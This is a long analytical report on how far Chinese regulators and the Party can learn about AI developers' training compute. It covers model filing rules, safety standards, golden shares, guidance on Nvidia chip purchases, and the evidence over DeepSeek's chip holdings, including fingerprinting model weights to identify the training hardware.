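The first draft of the Measures, from April 2023, would have covered all generative AI services, whatever their audience, and required every provider to pass a security assessment. Baidu, SenseTime and others objected, and the final text covers only services offered to the public within China, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy. Because of that change, the CAC does not see most training runs.

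### Two registries, one real test

Since March 2022, providers have had to register recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app, within 10 working days of launch. The CAC extended this registry in January 2023 to software that generates text, images or voices, according to Han Kun. A generative AI company usually registers its algorithm there first, a step that Bit Wise's sources call largely a formality. The public part of an entry covers the algorithm's principle, operation, uses and purpose. In the notice for its Qianwen chatbot, for example, Alibaba explains that it filters both the user's input and the model's answer.

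The model filing is much harder. Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city government guide, sets out the steps:

1. The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and collects a form.
2. It assesses the model itself, prepares the documents and opens test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it and applies again.
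4. The CAC in Beijing repeats the review and issues a filing number.

The documents include a security assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and test questions. The company also describes its algorithm and training data. One test account has the company's extra content filters on and another has them off, so officials can examine the underlying model. A company that only builds an application on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler registration that doesn't require the security assessment report.

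Scholars disagree about whether the filing system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang describes companies that merely register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that officials withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan in that officials get access to a service before launch and can keep it offline. A regulator with that power could presumably get companies to answer questions about their chips.

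The CAC may already ask developers about their training chips. Guangzhou's guide lists the file's headings but not every field of the form, and no public copy of the form has surfaced. The form that Peking University staff and students use to register AI projects, the *校内大模型项目登记表*, is an indirect clue. It has fields for the number and maker of the training chips, the name and ownership type of any outside cloud provider, and the location of the servers, down to the province or foreign country. Its categories of training data and sensitive uses closely match those in the national standard that the CAC's reviewers use. The university may have adapted the CAC's form, in which case the CAC has chip counts for every filed model, or the university may have added the chip questions itself.

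### How many services have filed

| By the end of | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

The 2024 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The last row adds the CAC's announcements for January and February and for March and April, which Digital Policy Alert tracks. The city of Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30% of the total, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

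The energy administration counted only 42 large clusters, so few of these services can be based on their own frontier training run. The list is still useful for identifying who builds models. Applications must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so an official can trace an app back to its developer.

### What the national standard covers

Reviewers work from a national standard, GB/T 45654—2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" means it is recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction lists filing as one of its purposes. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

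The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and copyright infringement. A company should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of the 31 risks. The Chinese text also requires the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

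None of its requirements concerns the amount of compute, the type of chip or the place of training. The table gives the nearest items.

| Subject | Nearest item | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | Assessors read the training records | Safety measures and test results |
| Type of chip | "separate the model training environment from the inference environment" | Leaks between training and public use; separate servers or a software barrier will do |
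| Place of training | Data from "domestic and foreign sources shall be reasonably combined" | The origin of the data, not of the computers |

The training records are the most promising of these, because they would normally show how long a run lasted and how many chips it used. An assessor could learn the size of the run from them, but has no instruction to record it.

Earlier versions of the standard covered hardware. Its predecessor, a technical document of February 2024, required a supply-chain security assessment of the hardware underlying each model, according to CSET. A draft of May 2024 still mentioned risks in the "software and hardware environment", in CSET's translation. The final text has neither passage. The drafters have not explained why, though a question about hardware would have been awkward for companies that trained on restricted Nvidia chips. Two related standards don't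 replace these passages. GB/T 45652—2025 covers training data, and the Cyber Security Association of China's standard on data-centre AI chips, in force since May 2026, covers the security of the chips themselves.

### Training runs that never reach the CAC

Officials can test a model only once it can answer questions, so a company files after the most compute-intensive part of training is over. Suppose a developer starts a 90-day run on 32,500 H100s on 1 January, then spends April and May refining the model and writing its assessment. The CAC would receive the filing in June, by which time the same chips could be two-thirds of the way through another frontier run.

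| Training run | What the CAC receives |
|---|---|
| Chatbot for the Chinese public | Full file, after training and before launch |
| Model for the developer's own staff | Nothing |
| Research model that never becomes a service | Nothing |
| Run that the developer abandons | Nothing |
| Service only for users outside China | Nothing under the Measures |
| Product sold only to companies | Unclear; officials may demand a filing |

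The last row is uncertain because people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials read "public" broadly and sometimes include products for business customers. Bit Wise also expected some companies to launch abroad while they waited for approval at home.

Many models are outside the system. Bit Wise reports that the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 large models in May 2024, of which only about 45% had been filed. Academic institutes had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public. The CAC presumably knows of more models than outsiders do, since it publishes only successful filings.

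Later versions of a filed service are another weak point. The standard tells companies to repeat their own assessment after an important update, and the Measures require them to amend a filing when its details change. Neither makes clear whether a much larger successor under the same product name needs a new filing, so one entry could cover several training runs.

### Estimating compute from a finished model

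Officials who have a model could try to work out how much compute went into it. Engineers use a simple approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per active parameter.

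Anyone can count the parameters of a model that its developer has published for download, but officials would have to ask about other models. The number of training tokens is usually harder to find, because developers rarely disclose it. Peking University's form requires this number for each type of text but has no field for parameters. If the CAC's form is similar, the regulator has the token counts.

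Chinese planners already estimate hardware needs from model size. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) states that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end cards, while models with around ten billion parameters or fewer need a centre of only about 100 PFLOPS. The approximation gives a similar answer for the smaller models. Running 100 PFLOPS for 90 days at 40% utilisation yields 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a ten-billion-parameter model on about five trillion tokens.

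For larger models, the parameter count is a much weaker guide. These are hypothetical models, with the H100s each would need for a 90-day run:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, all active | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 39,000 |
| One trillion parameters, 5% active | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 1,900 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on 20 trillion more | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4,500 |
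| 30 billion parameters, trained on a larger model's answers | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 600 |

**Mixture-of-experts designs** account for the gap between the top two rows. Such a model has many specialised blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Both models have a trillion parameters, but one took twenty times as much compute. Officials would need to know the share of active parameters, which is easy to find for a published model but hard to guess for a closed one.

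**Reinforcement learning** trains a model by trial and error. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and the developer adjusts it to favour the ones that succeed. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes another 6, so 20 trillion tokens add 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the third row. This more than doubles the total without changing the parameter count. These tokens might not appear in a declaration of training data, because the model produced them itself.

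**Distillation** means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model in the last row took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but if the developer first trained the model in the top row as its teacher, the total was almost 70 times as high. The teacher might never leave the company's servers, in which case the CAC would have a file only on the small model. If another company trained the teacher, the developer didn't need the compute to train it.

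The release date helps an official set an upper limit on training compute only if they also know how many chips the developer has. A company with 10,000 H100s that released its previous model nine months ago can have spent at most about 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the new one at 40% utilisation, assuming it rented no extra chips and began training after that release. The parameter count and date can therefore show that a developer needed at least a few thousand good chips, or that it couldn't have made a frontier run with the chips it admits to. They can't show whether those chips were smuggled, because an H100's performance doesn't depend on who imported it.

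### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes have extended the filing system to new products more than they have added questions about training. The November 2025 standard added detailed procedures for testing content, including rules for models that run on a phone instead of a server. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven such phone services had filed, and new Measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect that month, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI risk monitoring sets no test for models. The standard's 31 risks are almost all about harmful content, legal violations and errors, and it has no test for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems.

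Most proposals for earlier control have come from scholars. A model AI law that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in 2023 would have required a permit before anyone developed products on a national list of high-risk AI. The government has not adopted it. The NDRC said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on a national AI law, which would be the obvious place for a duty to report large training runs. Regulators could use the threshold of 10^26 FLOP that MOFCOM already applies to technology exports.

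The CAC might be able to ask about chips without waiting for a law. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that with the filing system "practice started first", and that formal law-making would perhaps follow. Provincial offices hand out the form, so the CAC could easily add Peking University's fields for chips, cloud provider and location. It would still receive the answers only after training. The university avoids this delay by registering projects that are still in development, along with their expected release dates, but it has authority over its own laboratories and staff. The CAC would need a legal basis to demand the same from a private company that has not yet offered anything to the public.

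## Regulators' and the Party's access to AI companies

The CAC may lack a legal basis for demanding chip counts from a company that hasn't launched a product, but officials often manage without one. They can call the managers to a meeting. Most large companies have Communist Party members on staff, and the state may own a few of the shares or have money in the funds that do. Officials could use these channels to learn facts that don't appear in any customs form or licence report. However, there is much less public evidence of what companies tell the state than of what the state tells them.

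### Party committees

The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, including private companies, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. *From Party Policy to Law* (Zeng, 2026) describes how this gives the Party a direct part in running companies in which it holds no shares, mainly state-owned ones. Neil Thomas of MacroPolo, a think tank on the Chinese economy, found that Party organisations had spread much further in large domestic firms than in small or foreign ones, but that it was unclear how much they affect strategy.

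A Party secretary at a large AI developer could plausibly learn about a big chip purchase, because Party secretaries often hold senior jobs in the company. ByteDance's Party secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also its editor-in-chief, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief from the corporate-data company Sayari, but that job concerns content. Researchers also mostly describe information passing from the Party to companies. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reports that a Party branch gives owners a route to policymakers and earlier news of policy. None of these accounts describes a Party committee reporting a company's hardware to its superiors.

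A company's formal commitment to the Party is weak evidence of what the Party learns about it. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, Lin and Milhaupt (2021) studied a 2015 policy requiring state-owned companies to write the Party's role into their charters. Between 2015 and 2018, about 10% of listed state companies failed to comply, while nearly 6% of private companies made the change voluntarily. Private adopters tended to have politically connected directors or chief executives, according to SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a Stanford summary of the study. A private company's charter may therefore signal loyalty without showing who reads its accounts.

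### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state holding, usually 1%, with special rights. Officials call it a "special management share", and in May 2017 the CAC ordered online news providers to adopt the system, according to Sayari. A year earlier, China's media regulator had advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times as *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023).

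The table combines those two sources with a Reuters report by Yang and Goh (2021) and Asia Fund Managers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next*.

| Company | Unit in which the state holds 1% | Holder | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology, since April 2021 | Vehicle of three state bodies, one of them a CAC-backed fund | One of three directors; control over content |
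| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao, since January 2023 | CAC's investment fund | New director, who shares a CAC official's name |
| Alibaba | Youku Film and Television | Zhejiang Media Group, state-owned | One director |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue, since October 2023 | Vehicle tied to the CAC | Not published |
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng, since April 2020 | Fund set up by the CAC and the finance ministry | One of three directors |
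| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology, since 2022 | Beijing's state broadcaster | One director; the company denies any veto |

The ByteDance holding is the best documented, because the Financial Times saw the company's charter and bylaws. Three state groups paid 2 million yuan for the holding and put Wu Shugang, a former CAC official, on the board. Wu has a say over "business strategy and investment plans", mergers, profits and the choice of the top three executives, though the other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters. He has much firmer powers over content, since nobody can appoint or dismiss the chief editor without his approval. The board meets at least once a quarter and whenever Wu proposes it.

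A director with those rights could ask for the unit's plans to buy chips, but the answer might not cover ByteDance's training clusters, because another company in the group may buy them. The unit holds licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao, while the parent company is in the Cayman Islands, and ByteDance says the unit has no visibility into its global operations. The two golden shares at Alibaba are also in companies that run video and a web browser. The known holdings are therefore well placed to pass on decisions about content, but it is only an assumption that they pass on anything about compute.

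Other golden shares may exist. Sayari notes that Chinese company records don't label them, so researchers look for clues such as a 1% stake and a new director with no history at the company.

### State investors and local funds

State money reaches AI companies on a much larger scale through ordinary investment. State-linked investors supplied over 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79% a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by deal value in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The fund behind Weibo's golden share has also invested in two AI companies, SenseTime and CloudWalk.

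How much an investor can learn about a company depends on whether it holds shares directly. A shareholder in a Chinese limited company can ask to inspect the accounting books and vouchers, which would include invoices for servers or rented compute. An investor in a fund normally receives the fund's reports and has no such right to inspect the records of the companies the fund owns. In DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, Tencent put in 10 billion yuan through a partnership that the founder controls and got no votes, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. The National AI Industry Investment Fund put in about 1 billion yuan, some 2% of the total, but invested directly and got voting rights. Other state-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.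 Nobody has reported what any of these investors asked about chips.

City and provincial funds probably see a start-up's budget before they invest, and a company that trains models spends most of its budget on compute. But a city that has invested in a developer wants it to succeed, and would gain nothing by telling a ministry that the developer's servers were smuggled.

### Legal powers to demand information

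Security agencies can legally compel companies to cooperate. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes, subject to an approval procedure. Under the revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, state security officers can read and take documents and data once a senior officer at city level or above agrees.

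An AI company would find it very hard to refuse a request for its chip invoices under any of these laws. But the powers belong to security agencies and are for security purposes, so an NDRC official who wants a chip count to plan electricity supply cannot use them. In the dealings over Nvidia chips, reporters name the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC and customs, but not the security services.

The state can send investigators into a company's offices, as it did with Didi, a ride-hailing company. In July 2021 the CAC and six other bodies, including the ministries of public security and state security, sent in a joint team. A year later the CAC fined Didi just over 8 billion yuan and accused it of evading supervision while pretending to comply. The inspectors evidently got what they wanted once they were inside, but by the CAC's account one of the country's largest platforms had defied its regulators until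 then. The case concerned personal data, but a team that could read Didi's databases could presumably have counted its servers too.

### Window guidance on Nvidia chips

Window guidance is the Chinese term for unpublished instructions that officials give companies in meetings or calls. Reporters learn of it mainly from unnamed people at the companies, so their accounts often conflict.

In August 2025, after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales, the CAC and other agencies summoned Tencent, ByteDance and others, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*. Officials asked why the companies needed Nvidia chips when they could buy Chinese ones. They also worried that documents Nvidia collected for American reviewers might contain client data. Reuters' sources said nobody had told the companies to stop buying. The Information,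 however, reported that at a meeting with more than a dozen firms, the CAC had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases altogether. Bloomberg reported that official notices discouraged use of the H20, mainly for government work.

In September 2025, the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, the Financial Times reported. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers, according to a Reuters summary in the Taipei Times.

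In January 2026, officials asked some companies to halt orders for the H200, and customs soon began to enforce the restriction at the border. The aim was to stop companies from stockpiling before Beijing had decided its policy, according to RTÉ's summary of a report by The Information. By the end of the month, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval for more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to Reuters' sources cited in Liberal.gr's *Η Κίνα ενέκρινε τις αγορές των τσιπ H200 της Nvidia*. Officials were still negotiating the conditions, and one source said the terms were so restrictive that customers hadn't turned the approvals into orders, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*.

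By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which cites Reuters. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers, The Information reported. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites a separate source for the plan, who named Alibaba. The reports of deliveries in August name ByteDance and Tencent but not Alibaba. Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, traces these reports to the Financial Times. The two companies' 20,000 chips were about 5% of the January approvals. Alibaba was therefore reported to have permission to buy, but no delivery to it has been confirmed.

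In September 2026, MIIT asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500 and told some of them that the government intended to approve the purchases, according to The Information, as cited in The Business Times' *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

### What the purchase requests told officials

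Officials first asked companies to justify their purchases, and within a year they were asking how many chips each company wanted. To get H200s, a company had to state how many it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). It also had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do, according to Feng. MIIT also asked companies how many RTX Pro 5500s they wanted and what they would use them for, according to ABC Color's *China sopesa permitir a tecnológicas que compren los últimos chips de Nvidia* (2026). ByteDance was considering buying as many as a million of them.

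These answers are probably the best information Beijing has about planned use. A company explaining why Huawei's chips can't replace the H200 has to describe what it will use the chips for, which for a leading developer is usually training. The Information reported in July that officials also wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). A company that requests H200s is therefore effectively telling officials that it intends to train.

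The quantities are less reliable. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by late January, according to Liberal.gr, about five times what Beijing then approved for the three largest buyers. A company that expects officials to cut its request has reason to inflate it, and to play down the chips it already has, since a large stock would weaken its case.

Purchase requests don't cover chips that a company gets from traders. Suppose a developer wins approval for 10,000 H200s and already controls 30,000 smuggled H100s. The two chips have about the same arithmetic speed. An official who knows only about the approved chips would expect a training run of 10^26 FLOP to take about 290 days at 40% utilisation. With all 40,000 chips, the developer would finish in about 73 days.

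American rules bar Blackwell chips from China, so companies have no lawful purchase to ask Beijing to approve. Traders in mainland China were nevertheless offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan apiece by the end of October 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by Channel NewsAsia.

Companies may also own licensed chips that are still in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips to China in the quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At the $30,000 to $40,000 per H200 that HotHardware gives, that is 60,000 to 80,000 chips, possibly more than have reached the mainland.

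### A platform, a start-up and an unknown operator

Officials' access varies far more between companies than the laws would suggest. The table compares three kinds of company, and most of its entries are inferences from evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Channel | Alibaba or Tencent | Moonshot AI | Little-known data-centre operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party organisation | Established committee | Possible, of unknown weight | Possible, often small or absent |
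| State owners | Golden shares in media units | Perhaps through funds | Perhaps a city landlord or lender |
| Nvidia purchases | Requests to central agencies | Its own request, or a cloud provider's | None if it buys from traders |
| Published accounts | Quarterly, with capital spending | None | Usually none |
| Regular official contact | Several central ministries | The CAC, over its chatbot | Local energy, planning and tax offices |

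Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies that publish their capital spending every quarter, so an official can compare a chip request with their accounts. They also depend on ministries for licences in dozens of businesses. Hiding a large purchase from a regulator who asked directly would therefore be very risky. They could still answer narrowly and leave out chips that a subsidiary or a lessor owns.

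Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, is private. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in it, and Sayari's 2024 list of golden shares doesn't include it. It also isn't among the six companies that Engadget names as having American permission to buy H200s. Lenovo and Foxconn are, and Tom's Hardware reports that they were approved as distributors. If Moonshot bought chips through a distributor or rented them from a cloud company, the first official record might name the supplier instead of Moonshot. But Moonshot is well known, so a ministry that wanted to know about its chips could ask the company and check the answer with its cloud providers.

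Little-known operators are harder to question, because officials first have to discover that they exist. Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged a Blackwell rack for a bank loan, had no public profile as an AI developer. Ownership can be equally obscure. A Chinese gaming company owned Megaspeed until Swiftdata, a Singapore firm, bought it in 2023, and it is still unclear who owns Swiftdata, according to Tom's Hardware. The set of companies also changes quickly. By Wang's account, roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered within two years. The officials most likely to have met a little-known operator work for a county energy office or a state-owned lender, and neither has a duty to ask where the operator's servers came from.

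### Can the Party learn anything it asks for?

Many foreign lawyers and officials assume that Beijing can get the information it wants from Chinese AI companies. When ByteDance's golden share became public, Paul Haswell, a Hong Kong lawyer, told Yang and Goh that such stakes would turn technology companies into near state enterprises. The security laws support this view, as does the Nvidia episode, when some of the world's richest companies dropped orders worth billions of dollars after unpublished requests.

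But officials can check that a company has dropped an order more easily than they can check that it has declared all its chips. Lin and Milhaupt's finding also counts against the strong view, since a tenth of listed state companies ignored a written Party policy that anyone could check by reading their charters. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, bears more directly on reporting. It found that recorded levels of coarse particles rose by about 35% as soon as China replaced manual air-quality reports with automatic monitors. This suggests that local officials had been hiding much of the pollution, even though Beijing cared about the subject and asked about it every day. MIIT's automated monitoring of data centres might have a similar effect on compute figures, though operators' systems supply the data and a company could leave servers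 unconnected.

Even when companies answer truthfully, their answers can stay in the ministry that received them. *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's study of energy projects, describes ministries that had to bargain because bodies of equal rank can't give each other orders. The Nvidia guidance came from several such bodies. The CAC heard the companies' explanations in 2025, the NDRC approves each H200 purchase, and MIIT collected the plans for the RTX Pro 5500. Customs has the import declarations. A senior Party leader could order all four to combine their files, and may have done so, but no published report mentions a common list.

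Beijing can therefore probably get a roughly accurate answer about a particular cluster from a well-known company, if a senior official cares enough to send inspectors. It is much less likely to know which obscure companies to ask, or to hear without asking that a developer has bought chips from a trader.

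## The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek is a well-known Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Beijing should be able to find out roughly how many chips it has. A state fund holds voting shares in the company, and journalists and American officials have spent two years trying to count its chips. Their figures range from about 2,000 to 50,000, mostly because they measure different things.

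### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is unusually specific about hardware. The company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, and Nvidia could lawfully sell it to China until October 2023. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and estimated a cost of $5.576 million.

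DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 are credible. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold for a frontier run. To finish in the reported chip-hours, each H800 would have had to sustain about a third of its peak 16-bit speed, which is normal. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours for the same model.

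The cost figure covers much less than many readers assumed. DeepSeek wrote that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for two months. Buying 2,048 of them at, say, $30,000 each would cost about $61 million. In a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1, the reasoning model that had made it famous that January, at $294,000 on 512 H800s. That excludes the cost of V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek also disclosed in the paper's supplement that it had used older A100s in preparatory work.

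Many developers disclose less about their chips than DeepSeek does. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public signal of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it studied. But DeepSeek's papers describe only the chips used for particular models, not how many chips the company has.

### How many chips it has in total

SemiAnalysis, an AI infrastructure research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips. It counted roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, some of them still on order, and put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. It did not publish purchase records.

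This estimate and DeepSeek's account of V3 can both be right, although readers often took the estimate as proof that DeepSeek had lied. V3's cluster of 2,048 chips is 4% of 50,000, and the rest could have run experiments, served users or done work for the hedge fund. The 10,000 H100s were contentious because Washington had barred them from China since October 2022. When a US official alleged in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

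A better source on the total is a leaked transcript of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering investors' questions. The session lasted about four hours in 2026, and the transcript leaked in July (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to 20,000 "H" cards and was chasing American rivals with a twentieth of their compute. DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round after the leak, reportedly because Liang was annoyed that the discussion had become public, which suggests that the transcript is genuine.

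The leaked figure is closer to SemiAnalysis's than it looks. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so SemiAnalysis's 50,000 chips come to roughly 24,500 H100-equivalents. It is unclear whether Liang's total included Huawei chips. He also said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*). By raw speed, 4,000 B200s equal about 10,000 H100s, which could be half of his total.

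Liang had reason to understate how many chips DeepSeek has, since a shortage helps justify raising money. But DeepSeek's behaviour gives his account some support. Since mid-November 2026 it has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read to free chips for training, according to the Wall Street Journal's article in Hindustan Times. A company with a very large hidden stock would have less need to do this.

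### The Blackwell allegations

Nvidia has never been able to sell Blackwell chips, its most powerful generation, to China, unlike H800s. The Information made the first detailed allegation against DeepSeek in December 2025, citing unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reports that smugglers installed Blackwell servers in data centres in countries where the sale was lawful, waited for equipment companies to inspect them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) gives the number as 2,000 to 2,300.

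Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea far-fetched, but promised to pursue any tip, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (2025). The idea looked more plausible in March 2026, when American prosecutors described a warehouse of dummy servers in the Super Micro case. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Euro2day's *Με απαγορευμένα τσιπ της Nvidia τo νέο μοντέλο ΑΙ της DeepSeek*. PhoneArena reports, without quoting anyone, that DeepSeek denied the story and said it was using H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C.

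In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official would not explain how Washington knew or how DeepSeek got the chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American hardware before releasing the model. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply.

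In November 2026 The Information reported that during DeepSeek's second funding round, its representatives introduced prospective investors to Century Litong and its parent, Jiangsu Lettall Electronics, as a source of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alice Huang-Linked Firms Reportedly Used DeepSeek Funding Round To Secure Nvidia Blackwell*. The parent, also known as Litong Electronics, is a listed company that rents out computing power. The companies invested in DeepSeek through special-purpose vehicles. They are linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, through her sister and her sister's husband, though she has no direct stake. They have reportedly imported 240,000 Nvidia processors into China since 2023, but that total may include models that were legal at the time.

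All three accounts rest on people whom reporters did not name.

### Will DePue's fingerprints

The strongest public evidence came from the models themselves. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers had released for download. His method works as follows, as Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, explains:

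1. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking starting values. A number called the seed determines the sequence.
2. The processor splits this job among its parallel units, so the number of units decides where each value lands. If 48 workers share the job, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 share it, the same values land at positions 1, 41 and 81.
3. Training leaves some starting values untouched, such as those for symbols that never occur in the data.
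4. A researcher can try many combinations of seed and unit count until one reproduces the surviving values.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper chips have 132 of the relevant units and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version. DePue searched about six trillion combinations and found a Hopper pattern in V3, which fits DeepSeek's own account, and a Blackwell pattern in both V4 models, released in 2026.

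He then tested the result on real hardware. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows from V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, and an H100 reproduced none. AMD's MI300X can imitate the Blackwell layout if about half of its units are switched off, but its arithmetic differs slightly. Of 377 values on which the two makers' chips disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. DePue also checked the method against 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it identified the hardware correctly each time, according to Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*.

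DePue's public claims went further than his report. On X he announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the companies had built their newest models on Blackwells, according to Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). The report says the evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). A developer could create the starting values on one machine and train on another. The pattern also can't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law.

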